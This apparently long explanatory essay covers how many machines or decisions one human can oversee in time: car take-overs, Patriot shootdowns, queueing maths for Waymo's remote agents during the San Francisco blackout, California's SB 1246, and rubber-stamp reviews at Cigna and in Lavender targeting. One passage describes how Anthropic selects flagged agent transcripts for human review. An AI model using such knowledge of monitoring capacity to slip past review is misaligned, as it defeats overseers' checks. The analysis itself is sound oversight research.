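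Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers took 1.35 seconds longer on average to take over when they had a larger time budget. Drivers who have time will check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. Response time therefore varies with the time available, so a designer can't measure it once and subtract it from any budget. If the manufacturer lengthens the warning by five seconds, drivers will use part of the extra time, and the measured margin will grow by less than five seconds. That isn't necessarily a loss, since an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite linked longer budgets with slower but better take-overs.

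Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, timed 26 drivers as they took over at the car's request, with no hazard ahead and no need to hurry. Before the request, the drivers either read a newspaper or watched the automation. They were substantially slower than drivers in the published studies, and those with a newspaper were slower and more variable than those without. Take-over times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 miles per hour, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. A car at that speed covers about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

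Even these drivers had some reason to be ready. According to The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars*, the requests came at random intervals of 30 to 45 seconds, so drivers had no time to become absorbed in another task. Stanton told the magazine that designers should accommodate the full range of response times instead of the mean or median.

Neither the mean nor the slowest unhurried time is the right number to design for. The driver who took 25.7 seconds to take back control might have managed it in eight with a lorry ahead. Experiments with emergencies show how fast people can touch the controls, and experiments without them show how long people take when they have no reason to hurry. The calculation should use the time people take to do the job properly when they are trying to be quick, so experiments have to score the driving as well as the reaction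 time.

### From holding the wheel to driving well

A driver can have her hands on the wheel without knowing why she has to take over. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles and found that researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some stop timing when the driver is physically ready, for instance when her hands return to the wheel. Others stop at her first deliberate input, usually defined as turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%. Liang and colleagues prefer the deliberate input, partly because studies found that the time drivers take to get physically ready varies little between situations.

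Turning the wheel two degrees only starts an intervention. The driver must then resolve the situation that caused the warning and continue driving by hand, which *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) calls "stabilisation". The paper cites a study by Gruden and colleagues in which some drivers braked but did nothing else to avoid a collision. It also cites two studies in which drivers could hardly ever stabilise the car in certain situations. The researchers in those two studies recommended that the car stop by itself without asking the driver. A designer who reaches the same conclusion should remove that intervention from the list.

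Liang and colleagues give a rough estimate of how much time drivers need after their first input. The time budgets suggested on the basis of the experiments they reviewed ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Where a study also reported take-over times, they subtracted those from the suggested budget. The average take-over time was 2.65 seconds, and the suggested budgets left another 6 seconds, so more than two-thirds of the recommended time came after the driver's first input. The average covers only a small set of studies with different standards of success, so it should not be treated as a constant. But a warning period based only on reaction times will probably leave out most of what the driver has to do.

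Because people and situations vary so much, Liang and colleagues argue against fixed time budgets. They propose that the car predict how long the current driver will need and then add a buffer. They also warn against asking too early, since drivers may treat the request as a false alarm. The idea is sensible, but a driver may need more time than there is. If a drowsy driver needs fourteen seconds and the car's sensors cover only the next eight, the car can't give him enough warning at that speed, though it can slow down or refuse to drive itself with him at the wheel. Nobody has yet measured the relationship between time budget, response and outcome well enough to say how large the buffer should be.

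Some cars give drivers far less warning than the times under discussion. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests with two real cars in situations that their lane-keeping couldn't handle. One car's takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before it left its lane, and the other's came 0.47 seconds before. The paper treats Zhang and colleagues' 2.72-second average as the minimum for a safe recovery, but their figure doesn't support that use. A more realistic minimum would be longer, making the shortfall even larger. A driver who waits for either car's warning has no real chance of recovering in time, although one who is already watching the road might see the problem coming.

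### Ten seconds, then a stop

Regulators have still had to set numerical limits. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on motorway-type roads without further input from the driver. The original version allowed them to drive at up to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h.

When the system meets something it can't deal with, such as roadworks or missing lane markings, it issues a "transition demand" for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a "minimum risk manoeuvre", typically slowing to a halt with its hazard lights on. The regulation allows this manoeuvre to begin no sooner than ten seconds after the demand starts, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. In the meantime, the system must keep driving safely and brake or swerve by itself if a collision becomes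 imminent. At 130 km/h, the car travels about 360 metres in those ten seconds.

The driver and the supervisor at the crossing both have ten seconds, but the consequences of being late differ. If the supervisor is late, a truck rolls over a crossing that someone may be using. If the driver is late, the car stops on a motorway, which is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous but much better than driving on blind.

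The evidence moderately supports the ten-second period. Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier review that considered less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and another that concluded 10 seconds seemed adequate. Ten seconds is also in the middle of the range of suggestions that Liang and colleagues collected. But in one study in their review, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15, and the unhurried drivers took up to 25.7 seconds. Ten seconds is probably enough for most drivers to start responding, but there is no good evidence that it is enough for nearly all of them to be driving well. This would be a serious objection if the regulation relied on the driver alone, but it also requires the car to cope when the driver doesn't respond.

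The fallback gives less protection when a driver responds too soon. If he wakes with a start and grabs the wheel after three seconds, he has answered the demand, so the car doesn't stop, and he is in charge of a situation he hasn't understood. The regulation partly addresses this by requiring the car to switch off films and other entertainment on its built-in displays as soon as the demand begins. But the car can't switch off the phone in his hand, and using a handheld device was one of the largest causes of delay in the experiments.

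### The Patriot shootdowns

Soldiers who supervise air-defence missiles have a similar role, but their mistakes have worse consequences. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) describes the timely intervention that Roff and Moyes asked for as now a point of consensus in the debate on autonomous weapons. The US Army's Patriot system, which shoots down aircraft and missiles, is a hard case for defining "timely". During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries destroyed two friendly aircraft and killed three men.

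On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the battery's software had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The soldiers had the authority to hold fire, but they had about a minute to decide whether to shoot.

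The soldiers had a minute, several times longer than most drivers get. But to intervene properly, they had to find out that the "missile" was an aircraft, and almost everything they could see suggested otherwise. The Tornado didn't respond to the electronic signal used to identify aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had less information about the airspace than other units did. They also had reason to think the missile was heading for them, so waiting felt like the riskiest choice.

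Time pressure, training and software all contributed to the Tornado's loss. The board thought that if the crew had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed, so more time could have saved the Tornado even if nobody had used it to think. The crew had been trained to recognise generic threats but not false alarms. A crew who had practised false alarms might have spent the same minute waiting. The software had also misclassified the aircraft, using criteria that covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the threat that Iraq actually posed. With tighter criteria, the crew might never have faced the decision.

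The length of the warning mattered less in the second shootdown, on 2 April, when a Patriot battery destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the soldiers were reacting to a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer ordered them to bring the launchers to readiness but didn't order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The soldiers still had a formal veto but didn't know the system was about to fire. Another minute would have helped only if someone had used it to check the mode.

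John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the US Army, gives more weight to how the Army had prepared its crews than to how much time they had. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he criticises the Army for automating the system without working out what people would still need to do, and for training crews in routine drills instead of the judgement they would need to overrule the machine. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached a compatible view in 2005, finding that the system operated largely automatically and that operators had learned to trust it. That approach suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries faced few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

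Hawley's explanation fits the F/A-18 better than the Tornado, because the board's finding about delay makes lack of time a larger factor in the Tornado case. Lack of time and poor preparation are also hard to separate, because a crew's training determines what they try to do in the minute they have. Agreeing with the software takes a few seconds, but disputing it may require a radio call to another unit, so a designer who times only agreement will conclude that the crew has ample time. If the call takes two minutes and the supposed missile would arrive in one, the crew cannot finish the check in time, and their authority to hold fire is nominal.

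## Working out how many machines one person can oversee

The supervisor at the port may have enough time to stop one truck but still act too late because she is busy with another. This will happen more often the more trucks she oversees, so a designer needs to work out how many she can handle. Robotics researchers call the number of machines one operator can supervise at an acceptable standard "fan-out".

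The number of machines one person can oversee depends on how often the machines need help and how long the help takes, so it varies by job. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) note that people in earlier simulations had controlled one to twelve aircraft, or one to eight ground vehicles, with varying amounts of automation.

### The fan-out equation

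Neglect time (NT) is how long a machine can run without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator needs to bring it back up, including the time she spends working out what is wrong. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, point out that one person can run more robots if each robot tolerates more neglect and takes less time to help. The simplest version of the equation is:

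fan-out = NT ÷ IT + 1

Suppose a warehouse robot runs for ten minutes and then needs one minute of help. After helping it, the operator has ten minutes before it needs her again, enough to help ten others. The fan-out is 10 ÷ 1 + 1 = 11.

This works only if the robots take perfect turns. When two need help together, one has to wait, so Cummings and Mitchell added waiting time (WT) to the equation:

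fan-out = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each robot waits one minute on average, the answer falls to 10 ÷ 2 + 1 = 6.

In their account, a machine waits either because the operator is busy with another one or because she hasn't noticed that it is in trouble, which can take her anything from seconds to minutes. They studied both kinds of waiting in a simulation in which one person supervised four drones attacking air defences. The drones flew their own routes, while the operator changed plans when something unexpected happened and gave the commands to arm and fire. Including waiting time cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, and most of the waiting came from problems the operator hadn't noticed. Even in a highly automated version, where she had to step in only for exceptions, the predicted capacity fell by 36%. Clearer alarms may therefore increase capacity more than faster controls would.

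The revised equation is awkward to use in design because waiting time depends on the number of robots, which is what the designer wants to find out. Suppose the ten minutes and the one minute are only averages, and individual times vary at random. A standard queueing calculation then gives an average wait of about 38 seconds with six robots and just over two minutes with eleven, so a designer can't use a wait measured in a trial with six robots to plan for eleven. Cummings and Mitchell present their equation as an upper limit, not as a prediction of how many vehicles someone could control in practice.

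### Why delays grow so fast

At a fan-out of eleven, the warehouse operator's utilisation, the share of her working time that demands take up, would be 100%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people performed significantly worse once their utilisation passed 70%. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007), which studied operators who redirect missiles in flight, is one source of this limit. A 70% limit would allow the warehouse operator seven robots instead of eleven.

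Applying the 70% limit unchanged to other jobs is risky. Cummings and Mitchell themselves call utilisation a "gross measure" because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of interaction. An operator who spends forty minutes of an hour answering simple questions has the same utilisation as one who spends them diagnosing faults, but they won't be equally tired. Redirecting missiles also differs in many ways from helping robotaxis or reviewing insurance claims. An employer in another field could reasonably use 70% as a first guess and then test it on its own staff.

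Even where the limit is right about people, it doesn't determine how long machines wait. For one operator who receives calls at random, with handling times that also vary at random, queueing theory gives:

average wait = average handling time × u ÷ (1 − u)

Here u is the utilisation, written as a fraction. For a task that takes 30 seconds on average, the results are:

| Utilisation | Average wait | Calls that wait more than a minute |
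|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds | 18% |
| 70% | 70 seconds | 38% |
| 80% | 120 seconds | 54% |
| 90% | 270 seconds | 74% |
| 95% | 570 seconds | 86% |

Raising the share of time the operator is busy from 70% to 90% means she handles 108 calls an hour instead of 84, but the average wait almost quadruples. Calls that arrive at random sometimes bunch together, and she can clear the resulting queue only in her spare time. She has eighteen spare minutes an hour at 70% but only six at 90%, so at 90% the next bunch often arrives before she has dealt with the last one.

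Whether 70% is acceptable therefore depends on the time budget. To keep the average wait to ten seconds, the operator could be busy only a quarter of the time, and some calls would still wait much longer.

The formula overestimates waits for some jobs. If every call took exactly 30 seconds, the average wait would be half as long. The formula underestimates waits if operators slow down under pressure. Hussein and Abbass describe a model by Donmez and colleagues that treats an operator as a server working through a queue, where her workload affects how long she takes on each task. A small slowdown can make waits much longer. With ninety calls an hour at 30 seconds each, the average wait is 90 seconds, but if she slows to 36 seconds a call, it rises to 324 seconds.

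Waits are much shorter when operators share a queue, because calls that bunch together by chance are spread across the group, though sharing doesn't add any capacity. Suppose seventy operators share one queue and any of them can handle any call. Each could be busy 90% of the time, and a caller would still wait little more than a second on average, because someone nearly always becomes free at once. But the operators would be well past the 70% limit, so their judgement might suffer even though waits were short.

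### The San Francisco blackout

All these calculations assume that machines get into trouble independently, an assumption that failed badly at the port. On an ordinary night, its forty trucks make one call every twenty minutes between them, so each truck runs for about 800 minutes between calls. Each call takes half a minute of help, so the simple fan-out equation gives a limit of about 1,600 trucks per supervisor. The port's supervisor is busy for only 2.5% of an ordinary night, but she couldn't cope with forty trucks in the fog, when many needed help at once.

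The fog caused a surge, which is when many machines need the operator at once, usually for the same reason. The best-documented example happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about a third of the city.

Traffic lights went dark across the areas where Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was operating. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they may also request confirmation from a remote agent that they have interpreted the situation correctly. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests. The agents fell behind, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

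The trouble built up over several hours. The Voice of San Francisco reported that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, later told city supervisors the cars had coped in the early stages. By evening, more and more cars were sending requests for remote checks. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) gives a timeline based partly on the mayor's text messages. At 4 p.m. Waymo told the *San Francisco Chronicle* that it was still serving the city. At 5:46 the mayor, Daniel Lurie, texted Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, that one of its cars was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo paused the service at 6 p.m., but Mawakana did not text the mayor that all the reported locations were clear until 8:24.

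On 2 March 2026, a committee of the city's Board of Supervisors held a hearing on the events. According to a summary by the county transportation authority (SFCTA), at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for forty minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the blackout. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, and the city's first responders moved at least two of those cars.

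Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from cars had also delayed answers on the telephone line it provides for emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that the city's dispatchers called the line 31 times and that emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once.

The transportation authority's summary gives the number of stalled robotaxis as "over 1500", but this figure almost certainly counts stops, not cars. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* cites Waymo's own data, which show nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. Jacobs' *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* reports that Waymo had just over 800 cars in the whole Bay Area at the time. Even if the blackout had affected all of them, each would have stopped about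 twice on average. The number of stoppages is more useful for studying the agents' workload, since a car that stops twice may need help twice.

Waymo introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when it first deployed its cars, and it says they worked well in smaller outages. Each check was sensible, but the number of checks grew with the size of the fleet and the number of dark junctions, and the company's ability to answer them evidently didn't keep up. Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about power cuts so they can cross dark junctions more decisively, which is one of several ways to prevent a surge in requests.

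The cars also had a fallback, which was to stop. When a single car can't handle a situation, stopping is usually the safest thing to do. But when dozens stop in the middle of junctions, they block other traffic, which may cause more cars to request help. Designers won't see this problem if they test the fallback on one car at a time.

Similar events followed the blackout. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo's cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. That November, Waymo reduced its Bay Area fleet before storms flooded the streets, then paused the service, but at least two cars still got into difficulty, The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* reports. Anyone planning staff numbers should expect power cuts,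 holidays and storms.

Missy Cummings, who co-wrote the 2008 paper on waiting times and later advised the US road safety regulator, drew a similar conclusion from the blackout. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), she calls for federal rules requiring companies to keep backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. In the same article, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake.

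### A surge in numbers

At the March hearing, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote operators to cars, but the company had published worldwide figures in February in *Advice, not control* (2026). About 70 agents were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars.

These figures allow a rough calculation, but it only illustrates the workload because the handling time and request rate are assumptions. If an agent takes 30 seconds to answer a request, 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute. If each of the 3,000 cars asks for help every 30 minutes on a normal day, the agents receive 100 requests a minute. They are then busy 71% of the time, and hardly any car has to wait.

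Now suppose a blackout affects 1,000 of the cars, and each of those asks every five minutes:

| Source of requests | Requests per minute |
|---|---|
| 1,000 cars in the blackout, each asking every 5 minutes | 200 |
| 2,000 other cars, each asking every 30 minutes | 67 |
| Total | 267 |
| Requests the agents can answer | 140 |

The backlog grows by about 127 requests a minute, reaching about 1,270 after ten minutes. All seventy agents would then need about nine minutes to clear it, even if no more requests came in.

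This simple sum exaggerates the backlog, because a car that is already waiting for an answer probably won't send another request. If each car can have only one open request, just under 700 cars are waiting after ten minutes, and the last of them will wait nearly five minutes. If the blackout continues, the queue levels off at around 900 cars, with waits of more than six minutes. It then looks stable on a manager's screen only because so many cars have stopped moving. If the power comes back after ten minutes and the cars return to their normal rate of requests, the agents still need about 15 minutes to clear the queue.

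The conclusion doesn't depend much on the assumed five minutes. The agents would fall behind if the cars in the blackout asked for help more often than about once every fourteen minutes. To keep up with a request every five minutes, Waymo would need at least 134 agents on duty, almost twice as many as it had.

Some of the other assumptions favor Waymo. The seventy agents include a specialist team that deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions, so not all seventy would be free to answer cars. Agents might also take longer than 30 seconds over each request in a blackout, for the same reasons that slow the supervisor at the port. But Waymo may be able to call in extra staff quickly or deal with the most urgent requests first. It said at the hearing it had created a form of triage since the blackout.

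### Advice and control

Waymo denies that its agents supervise its cars. In *Advice, not control*, the company says agents answer specific questions from the cars but don't drive them or watch them continuously. The car's software can use or reject the advice. On this account, the number of cars per agent shows little about safety, because the cars do the driving and each agent deals only with occasional questions.

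The objection is partly right. An agent who answers questions can serve far more cars than one who has to watch them, and one agent for 43 cars would be alarming if the agents had to spot hazards themselves. But if a car's software makes a mistake and doesn't detect it, the car doesn't ask for help, and nobody is watching it. The company therefore can't count on remote agents to correct such mistakes.

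The blackout also showed that a car may need "advice" before it continues. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that a Waymo car typically proceeds once it has the agent's advice, but during the blackout the cars stopped. If a car waits until somebody answers, a human is in the loop for that decision, and the length of the queue determines how long the car blocks the junction.

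In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies that develop self-driving vehicles about their remote staff. He published the results in Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. The report is openly critical of the industry, but it relies mostly on the companies' own answers. It makes five main findings:

- All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff help their vehicles.
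- Only Waymo uses remote staff overseas. They make up half of its remote workforce.
- Only Waymo has a substantial share of remote staff without a US driving licence. It requires its overseas agents to hold a local one.
- Average one-way signal delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds, and no federal standard sets a limit for remote assistance.
- Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but a recent case casts doubt on this.

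The companies' refusal to disclose how often their vehicles need help matters most for working out capacity, because without that rate nobody outside the companies can calculate how busy the agents are or how close an ordinary day comes to a surge. Signal delays matter much less when a car is stopped and waiting for help. Waymo's delay is 250 milliseconds for its overseas agents and 150 for its American ones, a trivial difference compared with a wait of several minutes. Delay would matter more for Tesla, which told Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

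The case in the final finding took place in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. Texas law forbids drivers to pass a bus in that situation. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, reports that an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, and nobody crashed.

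The car acted correctly until a person told it something false, which is strong evidence against relying on the car to reject bad advice. Markey asks whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection caused the mistake. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff doesn't explain it.

The agent's mistake isn't yet evidence of overload, because the preliminary account doesn't give the agent's workload, how long the agent looked at the picture, or what the picture showed. The investigators haven't determined the cause. If the agent was rushing through a queue, Waymo needs more agents or fewer questions. If the flashing lights weren't visible in the picture, adding agents wouldn't have prevented the mistake. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know how many other cars were waiting when the agent answered.

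### What California requires

California has since passed a law, Senate Bill 1246, on how companies must staff their remote operations. The governor signed it on 30 September 2026, and its requirements take effect on 1 July 2028. State Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, said in his office's *No Driver, No Oversight* that he wanted to end "the practice of one person monitoring dozens of vehicles".

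The version of California's SB 1246 analysed in April in the California Senate Committee on Transportation's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026) required one remote worker for every three vehicles. Amendments in May loosened this to one for every five, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). The final law contains no ratio.

Instead, the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires a company to have enough staff for remote drivers and assistants to "immediately respond to all calls or incidents" in which a vehicle needs them. The company must also have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions that it identifies as possible in its own planning. The staffing duty has an exception for when a wider telecommunications failure outside the company's control cuts off a vehicle's mobile connection. A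 blackout that knocked out mobile phone masts might therefore excuse slow responses just when many cars needed help.

Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected to the bill's fixed ratio because it did not account for how many requests vehicles make per hour, trip or mile. The criticism is fair because, by the logic of fan-out, a car that needs help once a day takes far less staff time than one that needs it every ten minutes. A fixed ratio would require the same staffing even if a company improved its cars.

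But a ratio of cars to agents limits the worst case, which an average rate of requests can't do. Suppose every car calls at the same moment and each answer takes 30 seconds. The last car waits one minute with three cars per agent, two minutes with five, and 21 minutes with 43. An inspector can also check a ratio by counting people and cars, without any data on requests. For Waymo's 3,000 cars, a ratio of one to three would have meant 1,000 agents on duty, which seems excessive when 134 could keep up with the surge in the example. The legislature's final approach makes more sense if "immediately" has a definite meaning during a surge, but the law doesn't specify a number of seconds.

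The law is more specific about other duties. Since July 2026, earlier legislation has required companies to answer their emergency telephone line within 30 seconds, according to Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026). The 53-minute hold would clearly have violated that rule. Under the new law, a company must also send a technician immediately when a car gets stuck and blocks traffic, and tell local authorities where its cars are during a fleet-wide failure. A city can seek a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician.

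Those penalties don't cover slow answers from remote assistants. The state enforces the staffing duty mainly through permits. It can't renew a company's permit, or let the company expand its operations, unless the company certifies that it complies. The rule that remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a suitable licence doesn't apply to assistants who only give advice. If Waymo's overseas agents only advise, as the company maintains, they can keep doing so from abroad.

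Companies will have to give the state quarterly records on technicians' response times, stuck vehicles and fleet-wide emergencies, and the state will publish summaries. These records don't include how many requests cars send to remote assistants or how long each car waits for an answer. A company could therefore certify that its agents respond immediately, and no one could check this from the published summaries.

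## Working out how many decisions one person can review

When Waymo's remote agents fell behind during the blackout, cars stopped in the street in plain view. A person who approves a stream of decisions can be just as overloaded without anything stopping. Suppose an insurer's software proposes to pay or refuse each claim, and a reviewer has to agree before the decision takes effect. If the software sends him twice as many claims as usual, he can still finish them by the end of the day by spending half as long on each.

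The queueing formulas describe this reviewer badly because they assume the job determines how long a task takes. He can clear a claim in about a second by clicking "agree" without reading it. A manager who checks the backlog therefore finds nothing wrong and may conclude that the reviewer has become more efficient.

The reviewer himself gets little warning. If the software is right about 98 claims in 100, a reviewer who agrees with everything unread is also right about 98 in 100. He learns of his mistakes weeks later, and only if the customer complains. He also starts from a proposed answer, and half a minute is too little time to form his own first. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, in which people were more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they saw it before forming their own.

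### The review-time calculation

The number of decisions one person can review properly is:

review capacity = time available ÷ time a proper review takes

The designer has to define what a proper review involves before timing it. For a medical claim, it might mean reading the doctor's notes, checking the terms of the policy and deciding whether the treatment fits the illness. If this takes four minutes and the reviewer has six hours a day for it after breaks and meetings, he can review 90 claims a day.

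The software sends the reviewer 600 claims. Reviewing each one properly would take four minutes, or 40 hours in total. One person has six hours for this work, so the insurer would need seven reviewers. With only one, each claim gets 36 seconds.

If the software gets 2% of claims wrong, there are 12 errors among the 600. The reviewer's catch rate is the share of those errors that he detects and corrects in time. Suppose it is 70% when he takes the full 4 minutes and 20% when he hurries. These rates are invented, but they show what is at stake in how he spends the day:

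| What the reviewer does | Hours needed | Errors caught, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried review of all 600 claims | 6 | 2.4 |
| Full review of 90 claims picked at random | 6 | 1.3 |
| Full review of the 90 riskiest claims, if they contain 60% of the errors | 6 | 5.0 |
| Full review of all 600 claims | 40 | 8.4 |

Concentrating on the riskiest 90 claims catches about twice as many errors as a quick look at everything. Seven of the twelve errors still get through, about two in claims he examined and five in claims nobody opened.

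The whole advantage comes from the ranking. If he picks 90 claims at random, he catches fewer errors than by hurrying through all of them, because the better catch rate doesn't make up for missing the 85% of errors in the claims he skips. With these catch rates, reviewing 90 claims catches more errors only if those claims contain more than 29% of the errors (0.20 ÷ 0.70), about twice the share expected by chance.

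The result also depends on what share of errors reviewers catch when they hurry. If they caught 42% of errors in 36-second reviews, the two policies would perform equally well. Unless an insurer has measured its reviewers' catch rates, for instance by planting errors, it is guessing which policy is better.

### When the ranking fails

The easiest way to rank claims is by the software's confidence, but the software can have high confidence in a wrong decision. If it has handled few cases of a certain disease, it may classify the usual test for that disease as unnecessary with high confidence, even though the test is needed. Those claims then go to the bottom of the list, and nobody reviews them.

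The insurer can check the ranking by setting aside ten of the 90 daily reviews for claims drawn at random from those that would otherwise go unreviewed. In the example, the reviewer would find an error among these claims about once every three weeks, or about once every week and a half if the ranking stopped working altogether. The insurer would therefore need months to tell with any confidence whether the ranking still worked.

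Counting errors also gives a wrongly refused blood test the same weight as a wrongly refused operation. A sensible ranking would multiply the chance of an error by the harm it would do, so some claims would get a full review even though the software is probably right about them.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses selection on a much larger scale to monitor the AI agents that do its research and engineering. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, one of its monitoring systems flags roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most urgent reach a person. People can read 50 transcripts carefully, but they rely on the automated review to pick the right ones, about one in every 2,000 flagged. The company also has a separate monitor that checks actions before the agents carry them out.

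Even a perfect ranking doesn't help if every person affected has a legal right to individual review. A customer whose claim ranks 400th doesn't benefit when the reviewer catches errors in other people's claims. Reviewing only the 90 top-ranked claims would deny that right to 510 people a day, and reviewing all 600 for 36 seconds each might well deny it to everyone. The insurer would have to hire more reviewers or limit how many decisions the software proposes. If the right covers only refusals, and the software proposes no more than 90 of those a day, one reviewer can still give each the full 4 minutes.

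### Cigna's bulk denials

In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation of Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, based on company documents and interviews with former staff. Cigna used a system called PXDX, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", in which an algorithm compared each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. Company doctors then signed the resulting refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

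One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, that is about 40 hours of work. At 4 minutes each, it would have taken more than 8,000 hours, the full-time work of about two dozen doctors over the same period.

The doctors weren't overloaded in the usual sense, though. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records, so halving their caseload wouldn't have improved their decisions. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created the system, told the reporters that reviewing each refusal by hand would be an "administrative hassle" and would require many more doctors. On this account, Cigna avoided overload by removing the part of the job that takes time, since the same doctors would have been overloaded within the hour if they had to open every file.

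Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. Muney said in defence that the list picked out claims Cigna had a right to refuse, and that patients could appeal. Two members have since sued the company in California, alleging that it failed to give claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. According to The Hospitalist, Cigna responded that it uses technology to verify coding.

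If PXDX only checks whether two codes match, a computer can do that alone, and a doctor's signature adds only the appearance of review. But Cigna's letters made a medical claim. One told Nick van Terheyden, a physician, that a $350 vitamin D test was not "medically necessary", although it had shown that he was deficient. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

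In one document, Cigna estimated that only 5% of patients would appeal a PXDX refusal, so the doctors would probably never have learned of most of their mistakes. The speed of the reviews doesn't show how many refusals were wrong. Many may have been correct under the policy, but the doctors reviewed them too quickly for their signatures to be the reason.

### Twenty seconds per target

In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine described similarly short reviews before military strikes. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine about Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. They said that in the early weeks of the war, officers often spent about twenty seconds on a person Lavender had marked before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. They also said the army knew from a sample that the system was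 wrong about 10% of the time.

Twenty seconds may be enough to check whether someone is a man. That check would catch the mistake if the software had listed a woman, since the officers assumed that the armed groups had no women in their ranks, but not if it had confused a man with somebody else. As with the Patriot crews, timing the quick check doesn't show whether there was time for the longer one needed to confirm a man's identity.

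The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether a person was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The two sides flatly disagree about what the system does, but they disagree less than it seems about the reviews, because analysts can be required to examine each target independently without having the time to do it. Records of how long officers spent on each target, and which intelligence they opened, would do much to settle the matter.

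Lack of time may not be the whole explanation either. One officer said he handled dozens of targets a day, but sixty targets at twenty seconds each would take only twenty minutes. Unless other work filled the rest of his shift, he could have spent longer on each. Officers also described pressure from superiors to produce more targets, which can shorten reviews even when the reviewer has hours to spare.

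### Approval prompts in coding agents

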